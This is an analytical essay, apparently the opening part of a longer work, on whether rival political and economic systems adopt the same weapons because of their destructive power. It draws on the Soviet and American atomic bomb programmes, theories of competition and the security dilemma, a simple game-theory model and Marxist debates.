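# Do rival political and economic systems adopt the same weapons because of their destructive power?

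## The claim and what would count for or against it

A common argument is that every state that can build a sufficiently destructive weapon and has a rival to fear will acquire it, whatever the state's politics or economics. The usual example is the atomic bomb. The United States was a capitalist democracy and the Soviet Union a communist one-party state with central planning. Each saw the other's system as a menace, and by 1949, four years after the first American test, both had exploded a bomb. People who make this argument reason that if two such different systems made the same choice, the weapon rather than the system must explain it.

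People now raise the claim in discussions of artificial intelligence because they disagree about why it is developing so quickly. The magazine Current Affairs names capitalism as one reason. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

The argument treats three questions as one: whether rivals feel pressure to adopt a weapon, whether they do adopt it, and whether their political or economic system changes either answer. A government can feel strong pressure to adopt a weapon and still decline, or it can adopt one for reasons that have little to do with any rival, such as prestige or lobbying by its own scientists.

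### Terms

Destructive power is how much a weapon can kill or destroy. Military usefulness is how much the weapon helps a state reach its aims, given what it costs, whether commanders can control its effects, and how the enemy is likely to respond. The two are easy to confuse because they often rise together. But a germ that spreads back into the state that released it may be enormously destructive and have almost no military use. A field radio is very useful to an army even though it destroys nothing.

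Nuclear weapons are the hard case. In *Technology and War*, the military historian Alex Roland (1997) explains that the hydrogen bomb made massive destruction affordable, at least for the superpowers. Their arsenals came to hold the equivalent of more than five billion tons of TNT, yet these were "the first weapon in human history that the holders dared not use". Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, counts Alfred Nobel among the inventors who thought that a horrible enough instrument could banish war, or at least restrain it. A weapon that nobody fires can still be useful, because the threat of it may deter an attack. Both superpowers may therefore have wanted the bomb as a deterrent, with destructive power only as the means. Since the bomb offered both destructive power and deterrence, the American and Soviet example cannot show which of the two explains its adoption.

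Adoption means taking a weapon into service, with crews, training and stocks. Before that, a state explores the weapon when its scientists study whether it would work, and pursues it once its leaders decide to have it and fund the laboratories and factories. A successful test may follow, then adoption, then perhaps use in war. A state can stop at any of these steps, and it can give the weapon up after adopting it. Restraint is a decision not to build, keep or use a weapon that is within reach, so a state that lacks the means has not shown restraint. The number of adopters depends on which step is counted. Many states have studied whether an atomic bomb was feasible, but only one has used it in war.

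The last term, the political-economic system, covers both a country's regime type and its economic system. The regime type may be democracy, one-party rule, military rule, or personalist dictatorship, in which one leader dominates the state and neither party nor army can check him. The economic system depends on who owns the factories and whether markets or planners decide what they make. The two can vary separately. China today combines one-party rule with large private firms, and Britain after 1945 combined free elections with state ownership of its coal mines and railways. The United States and the Soviet Union differed in both.

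Most statistical studies of weapons measure only the political half of the claim, usually with a score for how democratic a country is. If such a study finds that democracies and dictatorships seek a weapon equally often, that is hardly evidence about capitalism or planning, because the dictatorships in the sample will include both market and planned economies. Even the standard example tests the economic half less well than it appears to. The American bomb came out of a secret, publicly funded government project, and no firm developed it to sell on a market. The example is therefore closer to a comparison of two state programmes, each drawing on a different kind of economy, than to a comparison of a market and a plan.

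### Four versions of the claim

Someone who makes the argument may mean any of four things, and evidence that sinks one of them can leave another afloat.

The strongest version of the claim is that destructive power is enough by itself to bring adoption. A single state could refute it by declining to build a very destructive weapon, or by giving one up, provided that the state had the means to build the weapon, understood what it would do, and faced a rival. A weaker version says only that destructive power makes adoption more likely. To test it, we would check whether states adopt the more destructive weapons within their reach more often than less destructive but more practical ones. The threshold for "sufficiently destructive" has to be set before anyone looks at the outcome. Otherwise, whenever a state turns down a terrible weapon, a defender of the claim can answer that the weapon was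 not destructive enough, and nothing could ever count against the claim.

The convergence version holds that rivals end up with the same weapons whatever their systems, though not necessarily because of the weapons' destructive power. Rivals also converge when both decide that a weapon is more trouble than it is worth, so this version could be true even if the sufficiency version is false. Lasting differences between the arsenals of capable rivals would count against it, but a researcher would have to ask what caused them. An island state and a continental one, for example, may buy different weapons because of the sea between them. To show that the system mattered, the researcher would want to find that rivals with different systems differ more, or for longer, than rivals with similar systems in comparable positions.

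More cautious speakers say that the system affects how fast a state gets the weapon, what it pays and how many it builds, but not whether the state eventually gets it. This pace version would be wrong if the system made no difference even to speed, cost and quantity, or if some kind of system kept capable states from getting the weapon at all. A fair test needs a fixed period, because otherwise a defender can always reply that a state without the weapon just hasn't got it yet. Pace can also matter a great deal, since a ten-year lead in getting a weapon may decide a war.

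Finally, the pressure version holds that when a rival has a powerful weapon, or could acquire one, a state comes under pressure to adopt it but can still resist. Counting adopters cannot refute this version, because it allows for both adoption and refusal. It would be wrong if the records of capable and threatened states showed that their leaders hardly discussed the rival's weapon. It would also be wrong, or at least pointless, if no such state had ever resisted. This version is the hardest to refute and the least informative, unless its defenders can predict which states will resist and what they will lose by resisting.

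### Technological determinism

The sufficiency version is part of a much older debate about technological determinism, which the historian Barbara Hahn defines for the American Historical Association (2014) as the idea that tools and inventions drive change and humans do not. Historians of technology distrust this idea. Hahn's reason is that technology has human causes and would have no history without them. Historians in her field therefore study failed devices as well as successful ones. When one machine displaces another, they ask for whom it worked better and why those users had more influence than others. *Technology and the Production of Difference* lists prices, traditions, interest groups and government policy among the forces that historians generally credit with shaping new technologies. For a weapon, Hahn's question would be whether it is useful to the army, the treasury, the ruling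 party or the people who design it, and the answer may differ for each.

Philosophers of technology were once much more sympathetic to determinism. *Dilemmas of Determinism* traces part of the disagreement over it to the scale at which scholars work, and scale matters in the study of weapons too. A historian who reads the minutes of one weapons committee finds choices, quarrels and decisions that nearly went the other way, while someone who compares arsenals over three centuries may find states growing more alike. Both findings can be true, and some theorists connect them by arguing that competition eliminates states that choose badly.

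Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that military historians have generally avoided determinism as a category of analysis, although it has occupied historians of technology for about half a century. He warns that military historians can still assume it tacitly. Their attention to tactics, leadership and the experience of soldiers sometimes protects them from this. The risk is clearest in discussions of "revolutions in military affairs", meaning abrupt changes in how armies fight, which are attributed at least partly, and sometimes entirely, to technology.

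Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* (1942) shows how hard it is to avoid slipping into technological determinism. Wright, a political scientist, divided the history of war into four stages and made technology the defining force of the modern one, which he dated from about 1500. Roland points out that this gives technology the place in modern war that instinct has in fighting among animals, which is close to saying that technology causes war. Wright resisted that conclusion and insisted that political, economic, cultural and religious drives were still at work, so his scheme implied a determinism that his own analysis could not support.

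In *Is military technology deterministic?*, Roland (2020) went further. After reviewing a dispute between two other military historians, he concluded that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Taken strictly, this rules out the sufficiency version without any historical evidence, but it settles little in practice. If nine in ten threatened states adopted a weapon, the sufficiency version would be false, yet a defence ministry would still be wise to expect its rival to adopt it.

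Determinism can also affect events as a belief. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has consequences. The article's main historical example is the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard largely wrote and Albert Einstein signed. It warned that a new and extremely powerful bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped the sale of uranium. The letter helped to start the American project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Evidence of pressure therefore has to cover what leaders believed about their rivals as well as what the rivals had.

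### Why one pair of rivals cannot settle a causal claim

The American and Soviet bombs show that a state can build an atomic bomb without private ownership or free elections, which counts against blaming such weapons on capitalism alone. But they don't establish that both states built the bomb because of its destructive power. Both were very large, had able physicists and heavy industry, and had just won the same war, and each was the other's chief rival. Any of these could explain why both went ahead. The pair is also famous because both states built the bomb, so it can't be used to estimate how often comparable states do not.

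The fact that the United States and the Soviet Union both built the atomic bomb is only weak evidence that their systems made no difference, as some invented numbers illustrate. If the system makes no difference, and a capable state of either kind builds the bomb with a probability of 0.9, the chance that both build it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the system matters a great deal, so that one kind of state builds it with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of only 0.5, the chance is 0.45. Both states building the bomb is 1.8 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which should shift an open-minded observer's view only slightly. Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the two decisions as independent, and the Soviet Union built its bomb after the United States had shown that one would work.

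Better evidence requires varied cases, including states that refused a weapon, rivals with similar systems, and less destructive weapons. Theories of competition predict when rivals should become alike, and archives record what leaders knew and feared when they decided. Comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear states include those that refused the weapons, statistical studies compare the effects of regime type with those of threat and wealth, and long-run datasets track many weapons across many societies. Histories of weapons that upset the social order of their adopters, or that states banned or abandoned, test the claim where it is most likely to fail.

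## Theories of why rivals arm alike, and why they might not

### Competition and imitation

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known argument that rivals come to resemble each other. His *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states from one another, so each has to look after itself. A state that organises its defence badly loses ground to states that do it well, much as a firm with high costs loses customers to a cheaper one. Governments therefore copy whatever seems to have worked for the leading power. Waltz thought this would leave the major powers with similar weapons and even similar strategies.

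According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Waltz, states' conduct becomes more uniform than their cultures, regimes or histories, and a state will adopt a competitor's military practices even when they conflict with its own ideology. Waltz's example was the Bolsheviks, who began by calling for world revolution and flouting diplomatic convention. By 1922 they were sending a foreign minister to a conference at Genoa, and Lenin advised him to avoid big words. The notes also cite republican France's alliance with tsarist Russia and the United States' continued heavy military spending after the Second World War, neither of which ideology and tradition alone would lead one to expect.

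This argument involves both selection and imitation. In selection, conquest or decline removes states that arm badly, which can happen even if nobody understands why the others survived. Imitation is quicker, but it requires leaders who recognise what made a rival strong and can reproduce it.

Waltz claimed only that states in similar positions tend to behave similarly. In his theory, a threatened state can arm or ally with a state that is already armed. West Germany, which relied on American nuclear weapons, fits the theory about as well as the Soviet Union, which built its own. Destructive power has no special place in the theory, because Waltz thought states copy success, which is much closer to military usefulness. He therefore supports the pressure version of the claim, and the convergence version as a tendency among major powers, but not the idea that destructive power is enough by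 itself.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe used similar reasoning to defend technological determinism, a label he noted scholars mostly use to dismiss other people's claims. In his theory, military-economic adaptationism, societies may try many technologies and institutions, but military and economic competition limits which ones last. Dafoe presented this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also covers the constructivist view that people's interests and ideas shape technology. Customers, regulators and enemy armies all select among technologies, but by different criteria.

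Dafoe argued that determinists and constructivists can each be right under certain conditions, most prominently depending on the scale of analysis. His own mechanism operates over long periods, because competition takes time to remove or correct the choices that left a state weak. A pattern that holds over centuries does little to help predict whether a particular state will build a particular weapon in the next ten years. The mechanism also depends on severe competition, because states that lose nothing by arming differently have no reason to become alike.

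### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explained why states may arm against each other even if they all want only safety. The measures that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. A government that buys tanks to hold its border can't prove that it will never send them across, so its neighbour buys tanks too, and the first government takes this as a sign of hostility. The argument applies to states with any regime or economy, as long as no higher authority can guarantee their good behaviour.

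Jervis thought the security dilemma was less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. It is worst when attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, because even a peaceful state then has reason to arm early and heavily. If defence has the advantage and the postures differ, a state can buy fortifications that protect it without threatening anyone. A strong defence may reduce tension even when the same weapons serve both purposes. Distinguishable weapons can help even when attack has the advantage, since a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by not buying offensive ones. Geography and technology influence both which side has the advantage and how easily the postures can be told apart.

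Nuclear weapons are hard to place in this scheme. Jervis argued that their effect resembled an advantage for defence rather than offence, even though neither superpower could stop a missile attack, because the victim could still destroy the attacker in return. If so, a state with a rival has a strong motive to acquire a first arsenal that can survive an attack, but much less reason to keep enlarging it. The superpowers kept enlarging theirs, so either they did not see their position as Jervis did or something other than the security dilemma also drove the buildup.

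### A two-state game

Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard model in game theory, to show when cooperation is likely. In a simple version for weapons, two states choose at the same time whether to build one. A state pays c to build the weapon, gains v if it alone has it, and loses L if only its rival has it. If both build, each suffers a further harm r, which covers the danger of accident or war and the expense of keeping up. The outcomes for either state are as follows.

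| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0 | −L |
| State builds | v − c | −c − r |

Suppose, for illustration, that v = 6, L = 8, c = 2 and r = 1. If the rival refrains, a state gets 4 by building and 0 by refraining. If the rival builds, the state gets −3 by building and −8 by refraining. Building is better in both cases, so both states build and get −3 each, though each would have got 0 if neither had built. Neither state needs to make a mistake or wish the other harm for this to happen. People usually have this reasoning in mind when they say that rivals cannot help adopting a powerful weapon.

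The result depends on two comparisons, and changing either one changes the game. If the rival refrains, building is the better reply only when v is greater than c. If the rival builds, building is the better reply only when L is greater than c + r.

| | L greater than c + r | L less than c + r |
|---|---|---|
| v greater than c | Build whatever the rival does | Build only if the rival refrains |
| v less than c | Build only if the rival builds | Refrain whatever the rival does |

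If v falls to 1, because holding the weapon alone would bring little advantage, a sole builder gets −1, so refraining is the best reply to a rival that refrains. If the rival builds, a state still does better by building (−3) than by refraining (−8). Both states can therefore settle on refraining or both on building, depending on what each expects the other to do. Building and refraining have the same expected value, about −1.33, when the chance that the rival is building is one in six, so a state should build if it thinks the chance is higher than that. Two states that would much rather do without the weapon may therefore both acquire it, even when each thinks the other probably won't.

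If v is 6 again and one state's cost rises from 2 to 8, as the loss of foreign trade might cause, that state does better to refrain whatever its rival does. It gets 0 rather than −2 if the rival refrains, and −8 rather than −9 if the rival builds. The rival, whose cost is still 2, builds and gets 4. The two end up with different arsenals, although the danger to the trading state is as great as before. Refraining is better by only 1 when the rival builds, so if L rose from 8 to 10, the trading state would do better to build too.

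The trading state's high cost can also affect the rival's decision. If v is only 1 for both states and the rival knows that the trading state will not build, the rival does best by not building either. This depends on the rival being able to see the high cost and believing it is real.

A state's system can affect the calculation in several ways. A ruler who plans conquest or wants prestige will put v higher than a government whose voters would never let it use the weapon. A planned economy may be able to move scientists and steel by decree, which makes the weapon easier to build even when its real cost is high. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose support depends on foreign trade and investment have more to lose by seeking nuclear weapons. L depends partly on what the rival would do with its advantage. It is larger for a government that expects a capitalist or communist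 enemy to overthrow it than for one that expects only to do worse in negotiations. So hostility between two systems can be one reason both adopt the same weapon, even if neither system favours the weapon for its own sake.

An ally's protection can also change the answer. Suppose v is 1 and the protection reduces L from 8 to 2. Against an armed rival, refraining then yields −2 and building yields −3, so the protected state is better off refraining whatever its rival does. If each side could detect the other's programme and match it before the weapon was ready, neither could hope to be the sole builder, and the choice would be between 0 for both and −3 for both.

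Greater destructive power doesn't always strengthen the reason to build. It raises L, since a defenceless state has more to fear, but it may also raise r, since both sides suffer more if both have the weapon. If L and r rise by the same amount, the comparison between L and c + r doesn't change. Take a germ weapon that neither side can control, with v = 1, c = 2, L = 8 and r = 7. A state gets −1 by building alone and −9 by building against an armed rival, so refraining is better in both cases. The atomic bomb is different if deterrence works, because r stays fairly low as long as nobody uses it, while L may be enormous.

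The game treats each state as one decision-maker with one set of gains and costs. But a weapons laboratory may gain from a programme that its country would be better off without, and the taxpayers who bear the cost may never hear about it. The game also does not explain where v, c and L come from. Marxist writers have written a good deal about both problems, but they disagree with one another.

### Engels and the stage of production

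Friedrich Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that armament, organisation, tactics and strategy depend above all on the stage that production and communications have reached. Weapons have to be produced, he reasoned, and whoever can produce better ones wins. He was replying to the philosopher Eugen Dühring, who held that political force came first and economic power followed from it. Dühring had illustrated this with Robinson Crusoe, who enslaves Friday sword in hand. Engels asked where Crusoe got the sword, and what would happen if Friday appeared one morning with a loaded revolver.

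He supported this with a short history of war. Gunpowder and firearms required industry and money, which the townspeople of medieval Europe had, so guns became the weapons of the towns and the monarchies they supported. The towns and monarchies used guns to defeat the nobility's armoured cavalry and knock down its castles. Social change also altered how armies fought. American rebels who were used to hunting fought the British from the woods in loose order, and did not desert as mercenaries did. The French Revolution raised large, poorly trained armies that could not keep the rigid lines of professional troops, so they attacked in columns. In these cases the new method came mainly from a new kind of soldier, although Engels noted that lighter gun carriages and a better-shaped musket had also been necessary.

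One idea in this account is that armament depends on a country's level of industry, such as how good its steel is and how many engineers it has. If so, a market economy and a planned economy at a similar industrial level should be able to make similar weapons, and ownership hardly matters. Engels also thought that a revolution, by changing relations between classes, could change an army profoundly. Together, these ideas suggest that rivals with different systems may have similar weapons but differ in how they recruit, organise and command the people who use them.

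Engels also wrote about competition between states, a century before Waltz. He described the Franco-German War of 1870 as the first in which both armies had breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel. He wrote that the war compelled all the continental powers to adopt a stricter form of Prussia's Landwehr system, which drew much of the population into military service, and that competition forced each of them to spend more every year on its army and navy.

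His evidence on warships complicates his own argument. In the 1870s, according to Engels, English yards had built all of Turkey's armoured ships, almost all of Russia's and most of Germany's. Only three steelworks in Europe could make the heaviest guns, and two of those were in England. He took this as proof that naval power depended on large-scale industry, and he was clearly right. But Turkey and Russia had modern armoured ships without England's industry or form of government. The weapons available to any state depended on how far industry had advanced in the world as a whole. A state whose own industry couldn't make them had to buy them from a foreigner who might one day be its enemy.

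Engels expected the arms race to bring about its own end. Military spending would ruin the states, universal service would teach the people to use weapons, and socialism would break up standing armies from within. Yet the Soviet Union, which claimed to be building the society he had hoped for, kept one of the largest standing armies in the world. This counts heavily against the idea that socialist ownership removes the need to arm, and it is what Waltz would have predicted for a socialist state with powerful enemies.

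### Thompson and Williams on nuclear weapons

In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the English historian E. P. Thompson (1980) rejected the view, held by many Western socialists by then, that capitalism drove the arms race and the Soviet Union merely responded. He agreed that profit mattered in the United States, where large firms lobbied for contracts. But he argued that the state was always the customer and guaranteed the firms their return, and that weapons research on both sides began with decisions by officials. The Soviet Union had no private arms makers and still armed heavily. Thompson compared it to a badly run university with a huge engineering department that takes most of the research money and packs every committee.

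Thompson thought that the two states had become deeply similar, and he described this as "isomorphism", a word he borrowed from peace researchers. Each had a weapons complex that shaped its economy, research, policing and ideology, and each complex served as a justification for the other. He called the result exterminism, meaning the features of a society that push it towards the extermination of multitudes, whatever its leaders intend. "Weapons, it turns out, are political agents also", he wrote. He gave the example of European settlers, whose muskets determined their political relations with Native Americans. If the settlers had also had only bows, he argued, they would have had to negotiate.

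Thompson argued that if rivals simply reacted to each other, their arsenals should not have kept growing in quiet years. By his figures, the two arsenals grew from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, although he believed both sides had had enough for deterrence some twenty years earlier. Soviet weapons production seemed to speed up during the détente of the 1970s. NATO governments presented the new American missiles they accepted in 1979 as a reply to the Soviet SS-20, but planning for them had begun before the West had heard of the SS-20. In Britain, one motive for an expensive new warhead system was apparently to give the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory something to do.

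The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. He himself observed that researchers were already working on the weapons of the year 2000. A planner who expects the enemy to have a new missile in ten years has to start developing a response now, and from outside this would look like a programme running under its own momentum. Both explanations are probably partly true, since fear of a rival's future weapons also gives a laboratory a strong argument for its budget.

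Thompson quoted Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist, and asked what kind of society the missile factories give. The cultural theorist Raymond Williams, a fellow intellectual of the early British New Left, responded in *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament* by asking who had given us the mills and the factories. His objection amounts to a charge of technological determinism, because governments that already existed "consciously sought and developed" the atomic bomb during a total war, fearing that the enemy might be doing the same.

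Williams added that these governments were already burning cities from the air. The bomb gave them far more power to do what they had already decided to do. This suggests that the value of its destructive power depended on an existing strategy. A government with no plans to bomb cities might have seen much less use in an atomic bomb, at least until a rival had one.

Williams has the stronger argument about how the bomb began, since people chose to build it and could say why. Thompson was mostly writing about a later stage. He said that someone had chosen every increase in the arsenals, and he credited weapons with only "relative autonomy" from politics. He argued that earlier choices had created ministries, factories and careers, which then narrowed the choices of later leaders. That could be true even if Williams was right about 1945. Thompson, who said he hoped someone would refute him,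 went too far when he called the process possibly irreversible and expected war within two decades. That war did not come, and both superpowers reduced their arsenals.

Other socialists argued over where the pressure came from. Halliday, in *A Reply to Edward Thompson*, classed exterminism among the "internalist" theories, which locate the causes of the Cold War inside the two blocs. Thompson disputed this, and his account did include two states that provoked each other as well as two bureaucracies that sustained themselves. He called the logic reciprocal but not identical. American weapons makers tended to innovate, while Soviet ones tended to imitate and to modify existing designs. Soviet citizens also could not publicly ask why their country needed parity, so the main challenge to the military's share of resources came from inside the leadership, under Khrushchev. If this is right, the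 system affected the pace of the build-up and who could slow it down, but both systems produced much the same weapons.

Chris Harman's *Marxism and the Missiles* (1980) criticised exterminism from a different part of the left. Harman belonged to a current of socialists who regarded the Soviet Union as "state capitalist". They argued that military rivalry with the West had forced its rulers to squeeze workers and build up heavy industry, much as competing firms do. On this view, the standard example never compared two different systems. The label is open to dispute, but the causal point is good. Thompson too thought that three decades of confrontation had militarised the economy, politics and culture of both superpowers. Because rivalry can change the systems themselves, a fair comparison has to describe them as they were before the arms race altered them.

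### When competition can make rivals alike

All these theories make assumptions about what leaders can know, what their countries can make, and what happens to those who refuse to adopt a weapon. A generally sound theory may still fail for a particular weapon because one of these assumptions is false in that case.

Leaders have to see a weapon's value before they can copy it, and they often learn this through heavy losses in war. At St Privat in August 1870, the Prussian Guard attacked in a formation that its commanders thought suitable for modern rifles. According to Engels, the five regiments most heavily engaged lost 176 officers and 5,114 men in under two hours, more than a third of their strength. The soldiers then worked out for themselves that they had to spread out and run, and did so against orders. Engels followed military affairs closely, yet he concluded from the same war that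 weapons for land battles were so nearly perfect that no further revolution was possible. He was wrong, as armies were using machine guns, aircraft, tanks and poison gas by 1918. Engels misjudged the future of weapons that had just been used in a war, so it is understandable that a finance minister would doubt one that existed only on paper.

Doubt about whether a weapon will work lowers the expected value of building it. In the game with v = 6 and c = 2, a state that expects its rival to refrain should build only if it thinks the weapon has more than a one-in-three chance of working. A successful test or use in war removes most of this doubt for everyone at once, including the rival. Imitation should therefore be much more common after a weapon has been shown to work, and the first builder's decision needs a different explanation from later builders' decisions.

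The assumption Engels examined most closely is that states are able to build the weapons. The Turkish navy could buy ironclads from English yards, but nobody sells finished atomic bombs, so a state's own industry and scientists matter more for the bomb. Waltz was writing mainly about the major powers, so a poor country's failure to build a bomb is not evidence against his theory. Among countries that could build one, the political and economic system may affect how they find the resources. Thompson reported that in 1970 about a quarter of American physicists and a fifth of mathematicians and engineers worked in jobs related to arms. He had no Soviet figures, but he thought the Soviet share must have been significantly higher, because a less developed economy had come close to matching American weapons. Central planning may have made it easier to assign so many scientists to weapons, at the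 expense of other work they could have done.

The assumption that states suffer for refusing a powerful weapon is harder to defend, at least for the period since 1945. Outright conquest has been rare, and most countries have survived without nuclear weapons, though many of them had no nuclear enemy or had a nuclear ally. Selection can have had little effect among a few dozen capable states over eighty years, which is another reason to take Dafoe's condition about scale seriously. Military-economic adaptationism is more convincing for the spread of firearms over several centuries than for the bomb. In the shorter run, leaders act on what they think would happen if they refused, so exaggerated fears can make rivals arm alike even when holding back would have done them little harm.

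Arming can also harm a state. Engels thought that competition in armaments would bankrupt the states of Europe within a few years. He was wrong about the date, but he saw that military and economic competition may push states in opposite directions. Thompson similarly blamed the war economy of the Cold War for inflation, unemployment and worse public services in the West, and for shortages and distorted growth in the East. Dafoe's theory includes both kinds of competition, so it makes no simple prediction when a weapon protects a state from invasion but damages its economy. The Soviet Union matched its rival's arsenal but still broke up in 1991, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons. How far military spending contributed to the breakup is still disputed.

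## The first atomic and hydrogen bombs: what the archives show

### Wartime choices, 1939 to 1945

Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a chain of these fissions might power a bomb. Historians now know much about what their governments did next. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) was the first attempt at a comprehensive history of the Soviet project. The Russian government released many of the records only after he had finished the book. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he said the new material would change some things in the book but not the fundamental story.

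Holloway counts four governments that made a decision about the bomb during the war. Britain decided to build one, the United States decided to and did, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany in effect decided not to go ahead. Their physicists had started from much the same published science, so the bomb's expected destructive power cannot by itself explain why the governments chose differently.

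In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, where others had assumed tons. A government committee of six physicists, known as MAUD, checked the argument and reported in July 1941 that about twenty-five pounds would be enough and that the work might take two to three years. The time estimate mattered as much as the estimate of the explosion, because British and American leaders expected to still be at war with Germany by then. Churchill approved the project, and in October 1941 Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to explore it.

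Both governments feared, wrongly, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, continued to fear a German bomb, and its director, General Leslie Groves, sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. That fear had started the project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their bomb in July and used it against Japan in August.

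The German army took control of uranium research in September 1939. While its campaigns were going well, it saw little need for new weapons, and a few dozen scientists made modest progress. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, officials at Army Ordnance asked when they could expect a bomb. According to PBS, the scientists replied that they could build one in principle, but that it would take a great deal of time and resources. Army Ordnance judged that the research could not influence the outcome of the war, the Deutsches Museum recounts. It transferred the project to others, and work continued in laboratories.

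The same government spent money on rockets on a scale that PBS compares to the Manhattan Project. The V-2 rocket carried about a ton of ordinary explosive. German leaders funded it over the far more destructive atomic bomb because they expected the rocket to be ready in time. They may have chosen badly, since the V-2 did little for the German war effort, but they plainly did not base their choice on destructive power.

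Whether Germany showed restraint depends on whether a bomb was within its reach. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a recent history argues that the wartime economy could never have supported the necessary plants, and that the physicists knew this. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the research was a real weapons programme and that its scientists understood what they were doing. Some writers think that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's most famous physicist, deliberately hid how little uranium a bomb required. Holloway describes an intermediate view, that Heisenberg never tried to work it out. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked him in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists weren't serious.

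Japan's effort was smaller still. The army supported a group under Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo, and the navy supported another in Kyoto. Physicists whom the navy consulted in 1942 and 1943 thought a bomb was possible, but that even the United States would probably not build one before the war ended. Neither group got beyond laboratory work on separating uranium isotopes.

Soviet leaders had better information than the Germans or the Japanese but did almost as little with it. In 1941 the physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about ten kilograms of fissile material would make a bomb, and that October a British spy passed the MAUD report to Moscow. Nobody acted on the report. The German army was approaching the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin did not sign the State Defense Committee's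 *Decree No. 2352* (1942) until 28 September 1942. It ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. In this report's terms, the Soviet Union was then exploring a bomb but not yet pursuing one.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen to lead the Soviet bomb project, doubted that it was the right use of his time during a war. After reading the British material, he changed his mind about whether a bomb was feasible, and then complained to Beria about how little support he was getting. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the project employed at most about a thousand people, roughly as many as the German one.

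By 1943, the two democracies were committed to building a bomb, while the three authoritarian governments had not gone beyond laboratory research. How many years a country could wait for a weapon explains this pattern better than its type of government. The Soviet Union and Germany were fighting for their survival on land, and Japan was short of almost every material. The United States had spare industry beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Britain found the plants more than it could manage in wartime and joined the American project.

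### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

The Soviet project expanded slowly until August 1945 and then enormously. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The larger commitment came on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. This timing suggests that the expansion did not happen simply because the end of the war in Europe had freed the money.

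Stalin had known a good deal before then. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July and expected an explosion equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July and produced about four times as much. Yet according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) account of Holloway's book, neither Stalin nor Beria nor the foreign minister, Molotov, understood the part the bomb would soon play in international relations. Holloway has seen no evidence that Stalin knew of the plan to use it on Japan. Stalin was preparing his own attack on the Japanese, and after Hiroshima he brought it forward by forty-eight hours because he feared the war would end before he could join it.

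The edict of the State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a Special Committee of nine, two of them scientists, with its own staff and State Bank account. Stalin forbade any other organisation to interfere with the work or even ask about it, and told Beria to organise foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs. According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion* (1946), written after an hour with Stalin that January, Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale", quickly and crudely, without looking for cheap methods. He observed that the steam locomotive had been crude at first too. He also thought that a country which had suffered so much could still give several thousand scientists a very good life, with country houses and cars.

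In Holloway's reconstruction, Stalin did not expect an American attack, because he saw that the United States was demobilising and thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years off. Following Lenin's theory, he reasoned that rivalry among the capitalist powers would cause that war and draw the Soviet Union in. In 1945 he worried instead that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and he took care not to seem frightened while his scientists worked. Ideology thus shaped his forecast of when war would come, but a Russian leader with no interest in Lenin could have had the same worry about American bargaining power.

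Destructive power was part of the reason for this, since the explosion was bigger than Soviet leaders had been told to expect and its effect on a city was shocking. But Hiroshima also proved that the weapon worked and that the strongest remaining power had it and would use it. Stalin learned all of this within a few days, so it is impossible to tell from the archives how much each fact mattered. They do show that four years of reports about a bomb of extraordinary force had not been enough to prompt this response.

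### Two ways of building the same bomb

Neither government relied on its normal economic system to build the bomb. Private companies built and operated the Manhattan Project's large plants, but under government contract, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar above its costs for the plutonium works at Hanford. Stalin's edict took the Soviet project out of the ordinary planning system. Gosplan, the state planning agency, had to enter whatever people and materials the Special Committee approved as "special expenditures." A history of the committee published by the Wilson Center describes its authority as practically unlimited.

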